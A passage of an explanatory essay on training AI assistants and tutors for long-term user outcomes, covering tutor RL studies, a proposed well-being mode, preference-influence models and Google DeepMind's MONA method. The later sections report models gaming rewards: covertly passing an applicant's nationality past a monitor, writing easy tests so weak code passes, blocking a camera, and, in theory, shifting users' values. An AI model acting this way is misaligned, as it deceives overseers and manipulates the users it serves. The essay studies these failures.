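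Rewarding the outcome raised students' success rate more than the judge's verdicts did alone. A tutor trained only on those verdicts rarely leaked answers, but raised the rate by just 7.6 points. RL also largely preserved the tutor's own mathematical ability. The hard version's score on a standard test fell by 1.8 points, compared with 9.4 for SFT.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. Part of that trade-off probably comes from how they measured success. The simulated student attempts the same problem it has just discussed and can still see the whole conversation, so it can succeed by copying a leaked answer without understanding it. In the Turkish school, this would be closer to a practice score than an exam score. If the reward came from a different problem a week later, leaking answers might no longer raise it,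 and the tutor would need a smaller penalty for leaking.

The researchers acknowledge that real learning calls for a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned. Such a test is difficult to arrange with a simulated student, because the model's parameters don't change during the conversation. It learns only in the sense that it can reread what the tutor wrote. No time passes in which it could forget, and it doesn't miss out on practice by copying the answer. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) takes a step towards tracking the learner. Its method estimates the student's state from the conversation and chooses the tutor's general moves for their long-term effect.

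### From the training objective to the exam

A trial in Taipei came closer to connecting a long-term objective with a real exam. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in 2025. Every student had the same chatbot, prompted to withhold answers until the student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem.

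The algorithm keeps a running estimate of a student's starting level, learning speed and highest achievable level. To inform it, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and judges the quality of their questions to the chatbot. Counts of right and wrong answers would be of little use, because beginners in programming nearly always fail at first, often over a typing error. The algorithm then simulates many short sequences of problems, picks the one with the best predicted performance, and gives the student the first problem in it. After the student works on that problem, the algorithm updates its estimate and plans again.

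At the end, students took a written exam in person without AI. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher than those with a fixed sequence. Chung and colleagues say this is equivalent to as much as six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, which seems generous. A simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.14 SD, so the true gain could be much smaller. The Hechinger Report notes that the participants were volunteers. It also reports that students new to Python gained more from personalised sequences, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed one.

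The gain seems to have come from students engaging more with their practice. Engagement isn't necessarily a bad sign, and here the researchers could check it against exam results.

None of these projects trained a tutor's replies on real students' later results and then tested new students who had used the tutor. Scarlatos and Dinucu-Jianu trained the replies but had no real students. Chung gave real students an exam, but the algorithm optimized its own estimate of their mastery rather than their exam results, and it chose only the problems.

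The Turkish experiment suggests how a developer could train a tutor on real students' later scores. Because each exam problem had a matching practice problem, the developer could reward each practice conversation with the student's score on the matching exam problem an hour later, which would make credit assignment much easier. The developer would also have to subtract the score predicted by the student's previous grades, or the tutor would get credit for having strong students. The four sessions produced about 11,400 exam answers, roughly 7,000 of them from students who had a chatbot. One pass through Dinucu-Jianu's training problems takes 80,000 simulated conversations, so data from a single school couldn't replace the simulation, but it could show whether the simulated reward predicts what students learn.

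The exams would need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. If a tutor were rewarded for scores on an unsupervised online quiz, some of the highest scores would come from students who had asked another chatbot.

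## A proposed well-being mode and the objections to it

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Anderson and colleagues propose that developers train assistants for long-term well-being, but only for users who ask for it. When someone asks an assistant about a marriage or a career, people disagree about what a good result would be, and the same person may change their mind a year later. Tutoring is easier to judge, because students, parents and teachers mostly agree that the student should learn the subject, and a school can measure that with exams. Anderson and colleagues have reasonable replies to most of the practical objections, but they leave largely open the objection that an assistant trained on long-term outcomes can raise its reward by changing what the user wants.

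### Three roles to choose from

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. The user would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. A coach that pushes back would have to give a brief reason based on the evidence or the user's goals, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

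Given the cover letter from the first section, a concierge might correct the two commas, and a collaborator might ask what the applicant wants to emphasise. A coach would point out that the letter barely mentions the job, and that the applicant had said they wanted an interview.

In this mode, the assistant would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for everyday decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role, before suggesting outside help.

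An earlier abstract of the paper called on the field to reconsider training objectives in general. The published version proposes no change to the default assistant, which answers critics who think that preference training suits most people and that a coach would seem intrusive or moralising. But this also limits the mode's reach, because the users who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to turn on a coach. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, more than half picked the sycophantic one.

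### Training signals, from cheapest to most expensive

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant could answer that the other person is probably just busy. That may be true, and a rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to mark the answer down. Over several weeks, though, these answers can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the relationship. The paper describes three signals that could reveal the problem.

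The easiest option is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being. A good reply might help the user tolerate uncertainty, invite them to consider the other person's perspective, or offer comfort without endorsing their interpretation. A judge model could score these features immediately. Researchers would first have to check that such replies lead to better outcomes, since otherwise the score would be another untested proxy. The assistant could also learn reward hacking, such as adding a question about the other person's feelings to every reply, whether or not it helped.

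A value model can provide a signal that takes more resources to produce. It predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will eventually turn out for the user. Training can then reward a reply immediately if it improves the predicted outcome, using the potential-based shaping described in the first section. The developer must still decide which outcome matters and collect enough real cases to train the model.

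The hardest signal to collect is a comparison of whole trajectories, meaning all the exchanges between a user and the assistant over a period. Developers would ask users how things turned out and train the assistant towards the trajectories that ended with less regret or greater clarity, without needing to work out which reply mattered. But each comparison takes weeks to collect and provides at most one bit of information about possibly dozens of replies.

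Training would combine these signals with separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency, and would explicitly limit unjustified agreement and manipulation. The weights would depend on the context and the chosen role. The paper argues for the mode but doesn't build or test it, so nobody knows yet how a trained coach would compare with a default assistant that has a good prompt.

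### Alignment myopia and Claude's constitution

Denton and colleagues, a group at Google, made a broader case against short horizons in 2026. Their concern about alignment myopia, the narrow focus on immediate preferences, is that a reply can be good on its own and still contribute to a harmful habit. They trace this tension through four areas of well-being, shown here in simplified form:

| Area | What people notice at once | What may build up over time |
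|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort and faster work | Weaker skills and judgement |
| Relationships | Company and advice | Less tolerance for friction with people |
| Emotions | Relief and reassurance | Dependence and lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence and self-expression | Less trust in one's own judgement |

The evidence for these long-term harms is uneven. Randomised experiments support the concern about learning, but the trials described earlier found only small effects on relationships and little or no change in general well-being within a month. Denton and colleagues also cite lasting benefits, such as lower chronic loneliness among companion users who already had moderate social networks. Some of the proposed effects on society are still speculative, such as people contributing less to shared knowledge when they can get answers on demand.

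Denton and colleagues draw their most useful warning from recommender systems. Platforms that moved from clicks to "long-term value" mostly measured that value by retention, as Spotify and Pinterest did. A developer of assistants could do the same and wrongly believe it had solved the problem. They add that training on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, is generally still based on judgments of isolated outputs.

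*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's written principles for Claude, asks it to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that kind of reliance. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but relying on Claude may not be acceptable if they have said they want to improve. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

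The constitution also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic, which published the document in January 2026, says that it directly shapes training but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. The document sets a standard for Claude's behaviour, but it takes follow-up studies to find out whether people end up better off.

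### Sparse, confounded and private outcomes

Critics of the well-being mode can argue that follow-up data would be too noisy to train on and too personal to collect. Denton and colleagues agree that measurement is hard. Diary studies and panels don't scale easily, and an assistant is only one of many influences on a person's life. The results also tend to arrive too late to affect the model's training.

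An opt-in mode is harder to evaluate because people who choose a coach probably differ from people who don't. If coached users report fewer regrets, that may be because they were already more willing to hear criticism. A provider could control for this by putting a random half of the people who request the mode on a waiting list and comparing the two halves a month later.

Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the particular decision or behaviour. The specific questions matter more here because general well-being hardly changed in the earlier trials.

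To protect privacy, the paper proposes collecting as little data as possible, and only from users who opt in. It also argues that current practice isn't neutral, because developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone auditing the results. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't reduce the risk from collecting new data. The user in the romantic example would have to tell a company how the relationship went, and the other person never agreed to take part.

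Using outcomes only for evaluation would expose far fewer people. Comparing two versions takes a few thousand survey answers, whereas training on trajectories could require reports from many more users, linked to their conversations. Anderson and colleagues recommend starting with evaluation and training on the measures only after validating them.

### Deciding what is good for the user

Training for well-being requires someone to define it. Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users have a choice, are given reasons and have the right to overrule the assistant. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults, labels and interface design also steer people, and they want auditors to examine those too. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being vary between cultures. They advise against replacing immediate preferences with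 one fixed idea of welfare, and want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

The constitution relies on Claude to infer what a person would endorse on reflection, while Anderson and colleagues have the user choose a role in advance. A chosen role is easier to understand, and a user can't easily check what Claude infers. But the role may not fit the conversation an hour later, while inference can adapt to each request.

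Observing what people do and giving them more of it may not let a developer avoid this question, because people's behavior doesn't always show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would be less likely to misjudge the guest by refilling it.

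In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side gets value from each item until it has had enough, and weighs that against other uses of the time. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, and then the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Once the deliberate side has had enough, impulse therefore adds an average of

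p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

further items.

In a hypothetical example with an assistant, each exchange is worth 1.5 to the user until they have had enough, and nothing after that. Every exchange also takes time worth 1 to them.

| Version of the assistant | Useful exchanges | Exchanges on impulse | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More useful, p = 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
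| More tempting, p = 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Even more tempting, p = 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The more useful version of the assistant and the more tempting one both lengthen the average conversation from five exchanges to seven, but the useful version makes the user better off while the tempting one removes four-fifths of the benefit. Longer use reliably indicates a happier user only if users don't act on impulse, so a developer who cared only about the user's welfare could still pick the wrong version.

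Users in the model can foresee their own impulses. With the most tempting version, they would expect a conversation to leave them worse off, so they would stop using the assistant. Engagement would rise with each change and then collapse. The developer would eventually see the problem in retention data, but only after the wasted time had outweighed the assistant's benefits.

In the model, the deliberate side's preferences count as the person's real ones. This is also a value judgement, though a modest one, and it supports letting users choose a role before the conversation starts. A user who selects the coach on Sunday is like a guest who asks the host in advance to put the chips away.

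### Changing the product instead of the training

A provider could also build the well-being mode from prompts, role menus and reminders, without changing the model's training. These are faster to change and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features will keep conflicting with a model trained for short-term approval, and that later rounds of optimisation may erode them.

Earlier experiments partly support each side. In the Turkish school, a prompt was enough to make GPT-4 give hints instead of full solutions, and instructing a model to ask questions achieved much of CollabLLM's gain in satisfaction. But when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutor only for the student's success, it learned to give solutions away despite its prompt. A prompt can apparently change a model's behaviour a good deal as long as training doesn't reward the opposite. A provider could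 therefore start with a prompted coach, which would take little work, and use it as the baseline that a trained coach has to beat.

### An incentive to change the user

The arguments so far take the user's considered goals as given. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model adds a variable θ to ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). It stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate events. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action a can change both the state of the world s and the person:

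(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) drawn from T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ )

The developer now has to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single strategy is best under every θ the person could reach.

A hypothetical user spends each evening either on a hobby or chatting with an assistant. The assistant can gradually change how much the user values each activity.

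| | Value of an evening on the hobby | Value of an evening chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 10 | 2 |
| Values after influence | 3 | 12 |

Without the influence, the user spends their evenings on the hobby, and with it they spend their evenings chatting. The change is a loss of 8 points an evening by their initial values (from 10 to 2) but a gain of 9 by their final values (from 3 to 12). The user could report both judgements sincerely, and a more accurate satisfaction survey wouldn't settle which one the developer should use.

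Suppose the developer scores each evening by how satisfied the user is, according to the values they hold at the time. Suppose also that the influence takes five evenings of chatting, which the user still values at only 2. Each of those evenings scores 8 points less than an evening spent on the hobby, for a total loss of 40. Every later evening scores 12 instead of 10, so the assistant makes up the loss after 20 more.

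| Horizon | Total satisfaction without influence | Total satisfaction with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 evenings | 70 | 34 |
| 25 evenings | 250 | 250 |
| 60 evenings | 600 | 670 |

An assistant trained on outcomes over one week does better to leave the user's values alone, but training would favour changing them if the horizon were extended to 60 days, the period Spotify uses for podcasts.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a person can switch from one set of values to another but can't switch back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. In their example, an assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each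 further one at +100, so influence produces a net gain from the third step.

Asking the user only at the end strengthens the incentive to influence them. A changed user would rate the whole period by their new values and give it 12 an evening, while a user left alone would give it 10. Influencing the user then earns a higher rating as soon as the change is complete, without the 20 evenings of recovery. Regret surveys and ratings given in hindsight both risk creating this incentive. Carroll and colleagues put ordinary preference training in the same category, because raters judge a reply after it may have persuaded them. The ratings of Claude fit this pattern, since most users who had adopted false beliefs in those conversations expressed no regret.

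Evaluating everything by the user's initial values would protect the hobby, but it could also cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If the user already preferred chatting when the developer recorded their values, the assistant would have a reason to keep them from rediscovering the hobby. Serving someone's initial values can also make them miserable. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

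Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence users either. Clickbait raises the immediate reward from a user but lowers their trust later, so only a system trained on a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Flattery that users eventually see through works the same way. A longer horizon can therefore discourage one kind of influence while encouraging another, so the developer has to work out which kind is more likely in each product.

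The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a serious flaw in each. They either permit influence that people may not want or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the assistant's best option. One objective is based on the values a person would have developed without the assistant. A developer could estimate those values only from people who don't use the assistant, and the objective gives no credit for helping someone improve on them.

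Carroll and colleagues' own proposal lets the assistant follow a strategy only if every version of the user that it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant. Among the strategies that pass, the assistant picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In the hobby example, the initial user vetoes the influence because the value of an evening would fall from 10 to 2. Finding a local club might raise the value of an evening on the hobby from 10 to 11 by the initial values and from 3 to 4 by the final ones, so both versions would accept it. But a single dissenting version can block any strategy. A therapy chatbot is meant to change how people think, and some unhealthy version of a client might object to any useful help.

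In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Under Anderson and colleagues' rule, the assistant should comply, which respects Alice's present choice. But the right to overrule a coach gives her little protection if the assistant had learned that soothing her health worries made her more satisfied, and had soothed them until she stopped caring about her health.

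All these examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues tested nothing on people. The earlier trials suggest that assistants can shift preferences of this kind, though only slightly over a few weeks. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models, for example, had this effect on people's interest in AI companionship. Nobody had trained those models to maximise a later outcome, so the trials can't show how much more such training would shift preferences.

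### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A possible response is to keep the assistant's training short-sighted and have someone else look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, while MONA counts only two rewards, both for the current step:

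ordinary RL: maximise E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

MONA: maximise rₜᴵ + rₜᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval reward rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing the action's results. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgements, or a research team.

In the hobby example, an overseer would probably mark down a reply that encouraged the user to skip the hobby and keep chatting. The extra satisfaction on day 60 would not count in the training signal for that reply. A step with no visible benefit earns no approval, so the assistant has no reason to learn it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as an attempt at influence. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent's incentives are limited to the current step.

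They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary RL, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality covertly. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and this tone influenced its decision in the second step. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor rarely caught this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without that information, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

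A second experiment had the model write tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary RL, the model wrote easy tests and poor programs that passed them. The MONA version earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests. Both experiments had only two steps, far fewer than a month of conversations would have. In a small grid world with longer sequences, extending the horizon made an agent more likely to block a camera so that it could collect its reward twice.

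The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of each rewritten application on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned. They cite this as a concrete way that hindsight feedback, such as Liang and colleagues' method, can fail. That method addresses false or flattering claims within a single reply, which MONA doesn't fix. Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight feedback, combined with other remedies for single replies, would be safer for future superhuman systems.

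This reverses the ranking of Anderson and colleagues' three signals. A judge's score for each reply, which takes the fewest resources, is closest to what MONA requires. Comparing whole trajectories by their results is the most likely to reward influencing the user. A value model falls in between, because it scores a reply before the outcome but learns from past outcomes. It could detect that a user was becoming attached to the assistant and correctly predict high satisfaction in two months. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with prediction markets, where traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect a high score and so lead the overseer to approve the trick. A developer could reduce this risk by predicting facts that don't depend on the user's feelings, such as whether the applicant got an interview.

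MONA gives up discoveries that the overseer can't anticipate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who rewarded only promising-looking moves would have discouraged it. This loss could be considerable for an assistant, because people know little about which advice helps in the long run. If the overseer wrongly believes that warmth makes users healthier, the assistant will learn to be warm, and no later result will correct it during training. Developers could run trials between versions and update the overseer with the findings. Selecting overseers by outcomes would bring back some of the pressure to influence users, though probably much less than training every reply on outcomes.

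MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, so the assistant still has an incentive to impress the overseer. Standard preference training already treats each reply as a complete episode, and it still produced the flattering GPT-4o. An overseer who asks what will help the applicant next month should do better than a user clicking thumbs-up, but only if the steps are small enough to judge and the overseer can tell good advice from advice that merely looks good.

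In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They also described a compromise in which training counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's approval beyond that. For example, a developer could use measured results, such as whether the code works, until the conversation ends, and an overseer's judgment about the following weeks. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the effects of this mixture are hard to predict, because the assistant's later steps again influence what it learns to do earlier.
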